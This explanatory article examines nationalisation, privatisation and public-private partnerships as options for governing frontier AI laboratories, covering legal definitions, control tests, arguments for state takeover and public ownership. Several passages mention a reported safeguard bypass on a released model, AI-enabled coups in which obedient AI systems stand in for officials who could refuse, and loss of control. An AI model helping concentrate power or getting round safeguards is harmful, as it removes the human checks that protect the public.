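# Nationalisation, privatisation and public-private partnership in advanced technology development

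## What nationalisation, privatisation and public-private partnership mean

Nationalisation, privatisation and public-private partnership divide property, authority and risk between a government and private firms in different ways. Nationalisation transfers a privately owned firm or asset to the state, with or without the owner's consent. Privatisation transfers a state-owned firm, asset or activity to private owners. In a public-private partnership (PPP), a government and a firm share the funding, work and risk of a project with a public purpose, under a long-term contract or through a joint venture.

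Governments have used nationalisation, privatisation and public-private partnership for railways, power stations, telephone networks and weapons. The terms now come up in arguments about artificial intelligence because private companies run most of the frontier laboratories, the few organisations able to build the most capable AI models. A government could take over a laboratory, buy shares in it, contract with it, regulate it by law or leave it alone. Most of the vocabulary for these choices comes from people working on other problems, such as officials commissioning roads and hospitals or arbitrators hearing foreign investors' claims, and they do not always agree on what the words mean.

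### Nationalisation and expropriation

Investment lawyers distinguish these terms with some care because compensation depends on the distinctions. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a study by the United Nations' trade and development body, covers treaties that protect foreign investors and the tribunal rulings that apply them. It normally uses "nationalisation" for taking private property on a very large scale, across the whole economy or throughout one industry. "Expropriation" normally means taking one firm or one piece of property, such as a plot of land for a highway. The study notes that treaty drafters often use the two words interchangeably. In ordinary English, taking over a single bank also counts as nationalisation.

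In ordinary English, nationalisation can also happen by consent. A government that buys out willing shareholders has nationalised their company without expropriating anyone. Whether a company has been nationalised depends on who ends up owning it, whereas expropriation depends on what the previous owner has lost.

Expropriation can be direct or indirect. In a direct expropriation, the state transfers the title by law or decree, or simply seizes the property. In an indirect expropriation, the owner keeps the title but loses control of the property, or loses all or nearly all of its value. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which heard disputes arising from the Iranian revolution, described property rights "rendered so useless that they must be deemed to have been expropriated". When the loss happens gradually through a series of official acts, lawyers call it creeping expropriation.

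Most regulation is none of these things, even when it costs a firm a great deal. UNCTAD cites the tribunal in *Methanex v. USA*, which held that a non-discriminatory rule, made for a public purpose and with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to make it. So a government can gain considerable authority over a company through rules, contracts and pressure while the shareholders keep their shares. Some writers on AI call this soft nationalisation.

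International law permits a state to expropriate property only if it acts for a public purpose, without discrimination and with due process, and pays compensation. UNCTAD traces the first major phase of expropriations to the revolutions in Russia and Mexico and a second to decolonisation after 1945. Outright expropriations have been rare since, although governments bought large stakes in failing companies during the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

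UNCTAD's distinction between taking a firm and taking an industry is worth keeping, even if its vocabulary is not, because the two have different effects. A government that nationalised one frontier laboratory would leave the others in private hands, free to compete with it and hire its staff. According to UNCTAD, governments that nationalise an entire industry usually want to reorganise it, and they create a state monopoly in the process. Nationalising a country's whole AI industry would end competition at home but not competition from laboratories abroad.

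A government can also found its own laboratory without taking over private ones. This transfers no property and requires no compensation, though people sometimes call it nationalisation. Like any newcomer, the laboratory has to compete with existing firms for researchers and chips. If the government commandeers staff or equipment from those firms, it is doing more than founding a laboratory.

### Privatisation and state-owned enterprises

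In its narrow sense, privatisation is the sale of a state-owned company. The *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) uses the word this way. It is a standard for governments that own businesses, maintained by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. People also use the word more loosely when a government keeps its hospital but pays a firm to run it, or when it signs a public-private partnership (PPP). According to the PPP Certification Guide's *Types and Variations of PPPs*, PPPs are most often confused with privatisation where users pay the firm directly, as on a toll road. Unlike a sale, a PPP contract has an end date, after which the road normally goes back to the government.

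Governments often sell state-owned enterprises when they privatise and create them when they nationalise. A state-owned enterprise is a company that a government owns or controls and that usually sells goods or services. This definition is hard to apply mainly because either ownership or control is enough. The OECD counts a company as state-owned if the state holds a majority of the voting rights or has an equivalent degree of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board. It normally excludes companies that a government holds for a limited and well-defined period as a result of bankruptcy, so a bank held temporarily by the state after a collapse might never qualify. The IMF's *Methodological guidance on compilation and analyzing SOE data* (2026) uses the term for any government-owned enterprise, because legal terms vary so much between countries. In *Building a global dataset on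 state-owned enterprises*, Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas had to impose one definition of their own before they could compare countries.

Even counting votes can be difficult. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* gives the example of Maurel & Prom, an oil company whose shares carry double votes once an investor has held them continuously for more than four years. Under such a rule, a government could gain control of a company by holding its existing shares for long enough, without buying more.

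### What counts as a public-private partnership

Public-private partnership (PPP) is the loosest of the three terms. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021), a manual for government officials, notes that no single definition is accepted internationally. It defines a PPP as a long-term contract between a government body and a private party to provide a public asset or service, in which the private party carries significant risk and management responsibility and its pay depends on its performance.

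Most PPPs run for 20 to 30 years, according to the World Bank's *What is a PPP*. A firm that must maintain a building for that long has good reason to build it well, whereas a contractor who leaves after construction can do poor work at someone else's expense. The government specifies the result it wants and lets the firm choose the method.

Other bodies add or drop conditions. The OECD's *Competition in public-private partnerships* (2014) requires the private party to take on substantial financial, technical and operational risk, and to operate the asset as well as provide it. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Public Governance of Public-Private Partnerships* (2012) also includes funding the service in the private partner's role. The PPP Certification Guide, a textbook for a professional qualification in the field, does not require private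 finance and treats PPPs with significant private finance as only one family of PPPs.

These are differences of detail. There is much wider disagreement about short contracts, research grants and minority stakes, all of which are important in technology.

The World Bank does not count short contracts as public-private partnerships (PPPs). The Bank's main example is the management contract, under which a firm runs a public facility for three to five years while the state still owns it and pays for investment. The firm puts in little capital and leaves before most long-term faults appear. Yet the handbook *Public private partnership* lists management contracts, and even simple service contracts, among the options for structuring a PPP.

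Research grants are not PPPs by the Bank's criteria either. Its *What PPP is Not* excludes a number of "so-called" partnerships, including a joint initiative of the US Food and Drug Administration and the University of Rochester to improve trials of painkillers, and others for malaria control along an oil pipeline and insurance against terrorism. The Bank explains that some of these ventures involve no large investment, and that in others the parties promise only their best efforts. A scientist who receives a typical research grant also promises only to do the work, not to succeed. Much government support for advanced technology takes this form, and officials do call it partnership.

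On the strict view, a minority stake does not make a PPP either. The PPP Certification Guide counts only procurement contracts as PPPs, so a government that buys 10 per cent of a company and asks nothing further of it has only made an investment. However, the guide also reproduces a far broader usage from a 2008 OECD book, in which the term covers arrangements ranging from loose, informal partnerships to formal joint venture companies.

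The strict definition suits toll roads, for which the World Bank developed it, but it would exclude some of the closest cooperation between states and technology firms. The loose definition would cover nearly all government dealings with business. The definition at the head of this section, a long-term contract or joint venture with shared funding, work and risk, falls between the two. It includes joint venture companies but excludes three-year service contracts, grants and passive shareholdings, which already have their own names.

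National laws also define "concession" differently. Chilean law treats every PPP as a concession, while Brazilian law calls a partnership a concession if users pay for it in full and a PPP otherwise. The most common and useful meaning of "concession" is a contract under which a firm builds or runs a public asset for a fixed period and earns its money largely from users.

### Five questions behind the labels

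Arguments about these labels are often about five separate questions: who owns the asset, who directs its use, who pays for it, who bears the losses, and who holds it at the end. The answer can be a different party for each question. The table gives the usual answers for nine arrangements, assuming the asset is a single large facility such as a laboratory or a computing centre. Government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) describes a site that the state owns and a contractor staffs and runs, as at most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

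| Arrangement | Who owns the asset? | Who directs it? | Who pays for it? | Who bears losses? | Who holds it at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | The firm | The firm, within rules that bind the whole industry | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Procurement | The state, from delivery | The state | The state | The contractor if the price is fixed; the state if it reimburses costs | The state |
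| GOCO | The state | The state sets the programme; the contractor runs the site | The state | Mostly the state | The state |
| Concession | The state or the firm, depending on the contract and local law | The firm, to standards in the contract | The firm at first, then the users | Mostly the firm | The state |
| Joint venture | A company that both sides own | Both, jointly | Both | Both, usually in proportion to their shares | Whoever the agreement names |
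| Minority stake | The firm, in which the state holds some shares | The firm's board and managers | The firm, partly with the state's money | All shareholders, up to what they invested | The firm; the state can keep or sell its shares |
| State-owned enterprise | The enterprise | Its managers, under a board that the state controls | The enterprise, from sales, loans and state capital | The state, with any other shareholders | The enterprise, for as long as the state keeps it |
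| Full nationalisation | The state | The state | The state, which usually also compensates the old owners | The state | The state, unless it sells |
| Full privatisation | Private buyers | Private owners and their managers | Private owners and their customers | Private owners, unless the state rescues them | Private owners |

The nationalisation and privatisation rows describe events, while the other rows describe ongoing conditions. A nationalised company commonly becomes a state-owned enterprise, but a ministry could absorb it instead, and many state-owned enterprises were state-owned from the start.

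Ownership, the first column, matters less than one might expect, at least for infrastructure. Under a build-operate-transfer contract, the firm owns the asset until the contract expires. Under build-transfer-operate, it transfers ownership as soon as construction ends but still runs the asset. The World Bank sees little difference between them, because what matters is who has the right to use the asset and earn money from it. French law does not allow the choice, because whatever a firm builds on public land belongs to the public authority, which can grant the firm economic rights over it.

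That reasoning holds as long as the contract covers nearly everything that might happen. Where it does not, the owner normally has the right to decide what the contract leaves open, a right economists call residual control. A road contract can specify the surface, lighting and hours of closure for 25 years, but nobody could write the equivalent for a laboratory whose main product in five years' time does not yet exist. Ownership therefore matters more when the parties can foresee less. The OECD makes a related point in the background note to its 2012 recommendation, advising against PPPs for projects whose technology changes rapidly, such as those in information technology.

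### When does a government control a company?

State influence over firms ranges from light regulation to nationalisation, with many degrees in between. Statisticians have a rule for dividing this range, because they must assign every company in a country to either the public or the private sector. Their handbook is the System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring an economy. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the latest edition in June 2025 through its resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

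The UN Statistics Division, in its draft of the chapter on companies, separates control from ownership. It defines control as "the ability to determine the general corporate policy of the corporation", where general corporate policy means the main financial and operating policies that serve the corporation's strategic aims. A government can have that ability without managing the company from day to day or overruling its experts. In the draft's example, the government may set the criteria that a body uses to certify aircraft as safe to fly, while engineers still judge each aircraft. By the same reasoning, a government could control an AI laboratory without choosing its experiments.

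For private investors the statisticians use a plain test, more than half of the votes. A smaller holding may bring control in practice, since many shareholders never vote, but no figure below 50 per cent guarantees it, and a corporate investor with between 10 and 50 per cent has, in the statisticians' terms, only influence. Governments have more ways of getting what they want, so for them the draft gives eight indicators:

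- a majority of the voting interest;
- the power to appoint or remove most of the board, or in some cases to veto appointments;
- the power to appoint or remove key executives;
- a majority on the committees that settle important policies;
- a golden share (a share that gives a government a veto over named company decisions, whatever its financial stake) or an option to buy shares;
- regulation so tight that it dictates how the company does business;
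- a position as the company's only customer;
- conditions on loans or guarantees that go beyond what a bank would ask of a healthy firm.

One indicator can be enough. Otherwise the statistician weighs several together, and the draft acknowledges that the result is a judgement. The European Commission's *The Government Accounts*, the chapter of the European Union's accounting rules applied by the EU statistical office Eurostat, has a very similar list. It adds a few indicators, including whether a company needs official permission to borrow and whether a government can approve its budget or dividends.

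Three of the indicators are particularly relevant to technology companies: regulation, golden shares and sales to the state. Laws that apply to a whole industry do not amount to control, however burdensome, as long as the firm still sets its own general policy; the OECD takes the same view of good-faith regulation. A golden share counts only if it lets the government steer the company in normal times. Powers reserved for a war or a disaster do not move a company into the public sector until the government uses them, at which point the European rules usually require immediate reclassification. A firm that sells everything it makes to the state may be under public control, but even one small private customer normally suggests independence. If the government prevents the firm from selling to anyone else, statisticians treat it as public, even if the state owns no shares.

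Statisticians define the boundary by control, and lawyers define it by expropriation. A founder who willingly sells the state a golden share with sweeping powers has given up control but has not been expropriated. If a government cancels a firm's licence and ruins it, it may well have expropriated the owners without gaining control of the firm. Whether a government has "in effect nationalised" a company can therefore depend on the test used. The control test is the better guide to who is in charge, and the expropriation test to whether the owners have a claim for compensation.

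Statisticians also have to decide whether a PPP asset belongs on the government's books or the firm's. Under European rules, this depends on who bears the main risks rather than who holds legal title. These include the risks that construction costs more than planned, that the asset is unavailable or below standard, that demand is lower than expected, and that the asset is worth less than expected when the contract ends. The decision also depends on how far the government fixes the design and the prices. A government that passes enough of the risk to a firm can keep the project off its balance sheet, which is part of the appeal of PPPs. The OECD warns that PPPs can therefore hide what a government is spending.

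### A computing centre that runs over budget

A hypothetical case shows how the answers differ financially. A government budgets $10 billion for an AI research computing centre, but construction runs 20 per cent over budget, so someone has to cover the extra $2 billion.

If the government procures the centre in the ordinary way, the pricing clause determines who pays the $2 billion overrun. Under a fixed price, the builder pays, unless the government has changed its order or the builder cannot survive the loss. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays, because it covers the builder's allowable costs and adds a fee. The two can also agree in advance to split any overrun, and with equal shares each would pay $1 billion. In all three cases, the government owns the building from delivery and still owns it 25 years later.

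Under a GOCO arrangement, the government pays for construction and the operating contractor receives a fee for running the centre. The government therefore normally bears the $2 billion. It could have passed that risk to the builder by buying the building at a fixed price, because a GOCO arrangement specifies who runs the site but not who builds it. After 25 years the government owns the building and may have changed operators several times. With five-year contracts, the longest that the World Bank describes as usual for management contracts, it could have replaced the operator four times.

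With a concession, the firm raises the $10 billion itself, builds the centre and runs it for 25 years on the fees that universities and companies pay for computing time. The firm's shareholders and lenders bear the overrun. If they require a return of 8 per cent a year, the fees must bring in about $1.12 billion a year on top of running costs to repay $12 billion over 25 years, compared with about $937 million a year to repay $10 billion. The investors absorb the difference if the contract caps the fees, but users pay some of it if there is no cap and demand holds up. Under the OECD's principles, the government should consider compensation only where its own discretionary decisions changed the conditions, for example by imposing new security rules halfway through the work.

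The government still carries some risk, because firms typically set up a separate company for each PPP to keep the project's debts apart from their own. If a $2 billion overrun bankrupts that company, the parent firms may lose only what they invested, and the government is left with a half-built computing centre.

At the end of the 25 years, a typical concession transfers the building to the state. The shell, cooling plant and power connection may have years of use left, but the original processors will have been scrapped long before. The firm has little reason to buy new ones in the last years of the concession unless the contract requires it to keep replacing them.

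Nationalisation requires an existing private owner, so suppose instead that a company is building the centre for itself and has spent $6 billion when the government takes it over. The finished centre would be worth $10 billion. Tribunals often set compensation by fair market value, according to UNCTAD. If everyone still expects the remaining work to cost $4 billion, the unfinished centre is worth $6 billion, and the government pays the owners that sum. The remaining work then turns out to cost $6 billion, so the government spends $12 billion in total and taxpayers pay for the $2 billion overrun.

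If the overrun had come to light before the takeover, the site would have been worth only $4 billion, because a centre worth $10 billion still needed $6 billion of work. The government would then have paid $10 billion in total, and the former owners would have borne the loss. So even under full nationalisation, who pays for the overrun depends on what the valuers knew on the day of the transfer. After 25 years the state owns the building, unless a later government has privatised it.

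## The case for state takeover when states compete over AI

A government that owns a frontier laboratory has residual control over it, which a contract would not provide. Some writers expect governments to want that control badly enough to take firms over, because they are competing with other governments. The argument usually appears in fragments, but it can be set out in six steps:

1. States come to treat advanced AI as decisive for their security.
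2. A state that competes directly with another over AI needs the best systems, or at least better ones than its rival has.
3. Private firms, not governments, hold the people, computers, data and knowledge that produce the best systems.
4. A government could not rebuild all this in a laboratory of its own before its rival caught up.
5. Contracts and legal orders would give the government too little direction over the work and too little secrecy.
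6. So the government must take the firms over.

The competitors here are states, such as the United States and China. A government's own laboratory could lose badly to domestic firms without the government falling behind its foreign rival, provided the firms stayed ahead of that rival and sold the government what they made. So "the government could never outcompete OpenAI" does not by itself imply that the government must own OpenAI. The argument also needs to show that the government has to control the winner and that ownership is the only way to do it.

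### When AI becomes a security matter

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four events that could push Washington towards a takeover. A model might cross a recognised threshold in hacking or biological engineering, especially one that its developer considers unsafe to release. Officials might learn of a major advance too late. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough might alarm Washington. The article describes Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, as an early version of the first event. Press reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

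It is less obvious that a state needs the very best systems. jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that armed forces often prefer reliable equipment to the newest. jhallard makes an exception for cyberwarfare and scenario planning, where small advantages compound quickly. The argument for takeover therefore applies only to a fairly narrow set of uses, since a government could buy last year's model for everything else.

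### What the firms hold

Computing power is the easiest advantage to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The most powerful government machine in its data, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and would miss a secret government system, though one large enough to put governments ahead would be hard to hide.

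Firms are also spending on a scale that few public programmes have matched. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending for 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast $175–185 billion for 2026. The entire Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Congress could approve such sums, but chip orders take months or years to arrive.

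Skilled researchers are harder to get than chips. According to jhallard, a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th, which no civil service pay scale could allow. Even high pay may not attract them. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 jhallard still did not rank it with the leading US laboratories. Many of the most valuable researchers are already rich, and choose an employer for its mission or the problems it works on.

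Some of what Meta failed to buy is unwritten know-how, which a government cannot acquire by tender. According to jhallard, there is no settled recipe for a frontier model. Teams choose settings for expensive training runs under time pressure, partly by instinct, and some groups work well together for reasons that outsiders cannot copy.

Firms also learn from their customers, whose requests and corrections are used in the later stages of training the next model. Those stages can make a large difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. All three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. A secret state laboratory without a public product would have to find another source of feedback.

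The newest advantage is AI that helps to build AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the previous year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half and attributes much of the acceleration to computing power for experiments, which a firm has good reason to buy more of when its researchers work faster. The argument for state takeover is compatible with either estimate, because the firm has both the models and the computers.

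Firms also use models that nobody else can buy. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. A government that buys the best product on the market therefore gets an older model than the firm's own researchers use. Officials may not know how much older it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that, even for public models, the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

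### Does algorithmic progress make the lead harder to buy?

A rich state may not be able to take the lead in AI just by buying more computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

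This makes the lead harder to gain by buying chips, but it could also make it easier to copy. A researcher who changes jobs can take a method with them, and anyone who has the method needs a smaller computing centre than before.

Outsiders already share some of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. A state laboratory could have had all of these gains for free. However, the experiment stopped at 10^19 operations, and methods that do little at that size can matter a great deal in a large training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical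 example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Discovering which methods work at full size takes large computers as well as clever people.

Kaplan still ranks computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figure of 10^26 describes the training of a single model, without all the experiments that came before it. Tadepalli uses a simple formula for how people and computers combine in research:

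software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose a state laboratory has as much computing power as a leading firm but lacks the firm's best researchers and internal models, so it has only a quarter as much research labour, including work done by AI. It would progress at about 47 per cent of the firm's speed. To keep pace by buying computers alone, it would need about 5.4 times the firm's computing power. The exponents are rough, but with any similar formula, money can make up for missing know-how only at a high and rising cost.

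So Kaplan's evidence supports the claim that a government could not quickly rebuild a frontier laboratory. The rebuilt laboratory would also have to catch up with models that had kept improving in the meantime. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, although measured gains in what the models can do have not accelerated as much.

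How much time the government has to build its own models depends on what the firms do in the meantime. By jhallard's estimate, the leading US laboratories were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors in early 2026. That lead sets a hard deadline only if the government cannot use the firms' models until its own are ready.

### Would contracts and orders be enough?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the best recent evidence that contracts can fail. The company had already put its Claude models into classified government systems, but it refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that gives defence orders priority, and eventually designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Cairo Review argues that this kind of dispute makes nationalisation plausible,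 because a state will not let a supplier veto the use of something it considers indispensable. The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted, but it could still turn to other laboratories. A refusal would matter much more if it came from the only firm with the necessary system.

Secrecy is a weaker argument for a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, firms may be unable to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the government can help guard the weights without owning them. Government networks are not reliably safe either. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticises a draft law that would require developers to share weights with the US Department of Energy on request. Its paper, *The TRUMP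 AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), counts 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

A government can also gain much authority without owning anything. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos model, because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the DPA, read literally, might allow a president to reserve enough computing power to end frontier training outside a government project, though lawyers dispute this.

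China fits the argument least well. The Chinese government has far more power over its companies than Washington has and would face fewer obstacles to seizing a laboratory. Yet the Cairo Review expects it to keep steering its AI firms through registration rules, procurement and access to computing, because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. The argument is weakest in concluding that competition between states means a government "must" take over, because that does not follow if the state best able to nationalise its laboratories has good reason not to.

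### Who predicts a takeover and who wants one

The text most often associated with the argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all intellectual work. He expected the leading laboratories to join more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture or something like defence contracting. He also thought that no start-up could be trusted to protect such a technology from foreign spies, and that the United States and its allies had to build it first. The predicted date is still a year or two away. The Cairo Review judges that Washington is not close to formal nationalisation, but that soft nationalisation is already under way.

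In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. These measures are much closer to procurement or partnership than to nationalisation, although the Manhattan Project comparison suggests government laboratories.

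Two papers examine a government-led project without recommending one. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable, but designs safeguards in case it happens. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take their scenario of a "US National Project" from Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and reject it as unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

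The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The stated purpose of these options is to prevent or manage superintelligence, with no mention of beating a rival to it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the two senators defend planning for extreme scenarios as a strength of the bill.

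The bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's figures it would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. The energy secretary could propose a new threshold, but Congress would have to approve it. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no further action by June 2026. Unless the bill passes, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

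In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a much longer text, the discussion draft that the Foundation for American Innovation criticises. The foundation says the draft would direct the Department of Energy to study the nationalisation of AI laboratories, and the Cairo Review quotes the same phrase about "potential nationalization" from it. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the testing programme but does not mention nationalisation. A discussion draft invites comment and has no legal force.

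Aschenbrenner and the commission wanted the government to drive AI development, but neither proposed nationalising anything, and both expected the government to work largely through private firms. So fewer people openly argue for state ownership than the frequent talk of a Manhattan Project suggests.

### The danger of concentrated power

A government that nationalised AI development to compete with other states would probably take over more than one firm. According to jhallard, the leading US laboratories overtake one another within weeks, so a government that nationalised only today's leader might soon own the runner-up. To be sure of having the best system, it would have to take over several laboratories and probably merge them.

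Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, examined such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It found the overall effect very uncertain but tentatively opposed centralising, mainly because of the power a single project would give whoever ran it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a leader could use that power. Overthrowing a constitution has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems that obey the leader can do their work, their refusal would no longer stop the leader. With several independent laboratories, other people in the country would at least have comparable systems to help them detect and resist a coup.

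Defenders of a state project can reply that a few unelected executives already hold concentrated power over AI, while courts, legislatures and elections restrain governments. This is a good reason not to be complacent about private laboratories, but nationalisation would give control of the most capable AI to an organisation that, unlike a firm, already commands soldiers, police and prisons.

A more practical reply is to build checks into the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts authorised by Congress to block the training of new models, an internal audit team, and protected channels for staff who disagree. These safeguards would help, but Congress would have to create them before or during the takeover, and a government that acts because it fears losing a race will be reluctant to wait. Secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to know whether the board was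 being ignored.

### How rivals might respond

Other states would have to decide how to respond to a takeover. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a Manhattan Project for AI would undermine the security it was meant to provide, because an open bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage. A rival that expected to lose its security permanently would have little reason to wait, and could start with cyberattacks on the project and escalate to missile strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

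Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war as high for a US National Project and medium for continued private development with light regulation. They give the same ratings to the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a permanent authoritarian regime. In return, they rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low under a national project and high under private development, because a single project can keep its models from spreading. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high either way. All these ratings are their judgements rather than measurements.

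The best reply to this objection is that rivals may already be alarmed. The Cairo Review argues that when US firms and officials describe AI as catastrophically dangerous and also say America must stay ahead of China in it, Beijing can reasonably conclude that the laboratories are part of a national-security project, whoever owns them. A formal takeover might then change little. But it would still be a public act on a known date, and would remove any remaining doubt about the government's intentions while the laboratories were busy reorganising.

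Deterrence by sabotage also requires rivals to see each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think this is possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but are unsure that it will last. Kaplan's figures make that less certain. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worries that the figures undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. One commenter adds that covert projects may be easier than planners assumed. Another, Vladimir Nesov, thinks the most capable Claude models probably did need more than 10^26 operations. If secret projects become feasible, sabotage is a weaker threat against a nationalised laboratory, but each side then has to guess what the other is hiding, which may be no safer.

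### Why the firms' lead also makes takeover risky

A state would take over the firms to gain their lead, but the takeover could destroy it. Much of that lead depends on people who can resign and on unwritten working habits. jhallard thinks coercion could leave a government owning a laboratory that is no longer at the frontier.

Even a modest slowdown would matter when the lead over the rival is short. If the lead is seven months, jhallard's figure, and the rival keeps up its present pace, nationalised laboratories working at 80 per cent of their former speed would lose it in 35 months. At half speed they would lose it in 14. A complete stop of seven months for security clearances, lawsuits and a move to guarded premises would also eliminate it. The case for taking over the firms is stronger when their advantages are hard to rebuild, but a takeover that damaged those advantages would then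 do more harm.

This balance could change as AI does more of the research. Know-how that employees now hold would increasingly sit in model weights and computing centres, which a government can seize and keep even if staff resign. A takeover would then be less likely to make the state lose its lead. It would also be more dangerous politically, because the project would depend on fewer people who could refuse to take part.

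## The case for public ownership so that the public shares the gains

One argument for public ownership of AI is that the public should share the income from AI and have a say in how firms develop it. Unlike the argument from competition between states, this one would hold even if only one country had the technology. In the findings that open the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, Senator Bernie Sanders calls AI a "public resource". He reasons that its value comes from books, songs, computer code, research and conversations that people have produced over generations, but that a small number of owners collect most of the income.

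Sharing income and sharing control are separate aims. A government could pay every citizen a yearly sum from AI profits and still leave all decisions to company boards. It could also control a laboratory that never makes a profit.

Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute disputes the comparison with a natural resource. He points out that Norway and Alaska built their public funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The US government has never owned the world's books and conversations. If AI firms used people's work without paying, they arguably owe the writers and artists, many of them foreign, rather than every American equally. The argument about control does not depend on who owned or wrote the training data, because people can claim a say in decisions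 that threaten their jobs.

### Public agencies in place of failed companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not Senator Bernie Sanders) propose that the government turn the two companies into public agencies, but only if investors give up on them (2026). They doubt that either company will ever make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones behave much alike, and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only slightly behind.

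One proposal for public ownership of AI would divide the work in two. Product development would go to something like a national laboratory, publicly managed and overseen by Congress. Computing operations would resemble a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution and strict rules on how to balance users' fees against the need to raise capital. The agencies would take no money from advertisers, train only on properly licensed data and aim for useful tools rather than AGI. Executives and investors would get no generous exit payouts, and researchers would have to accept pay in line with the civil service or leave.

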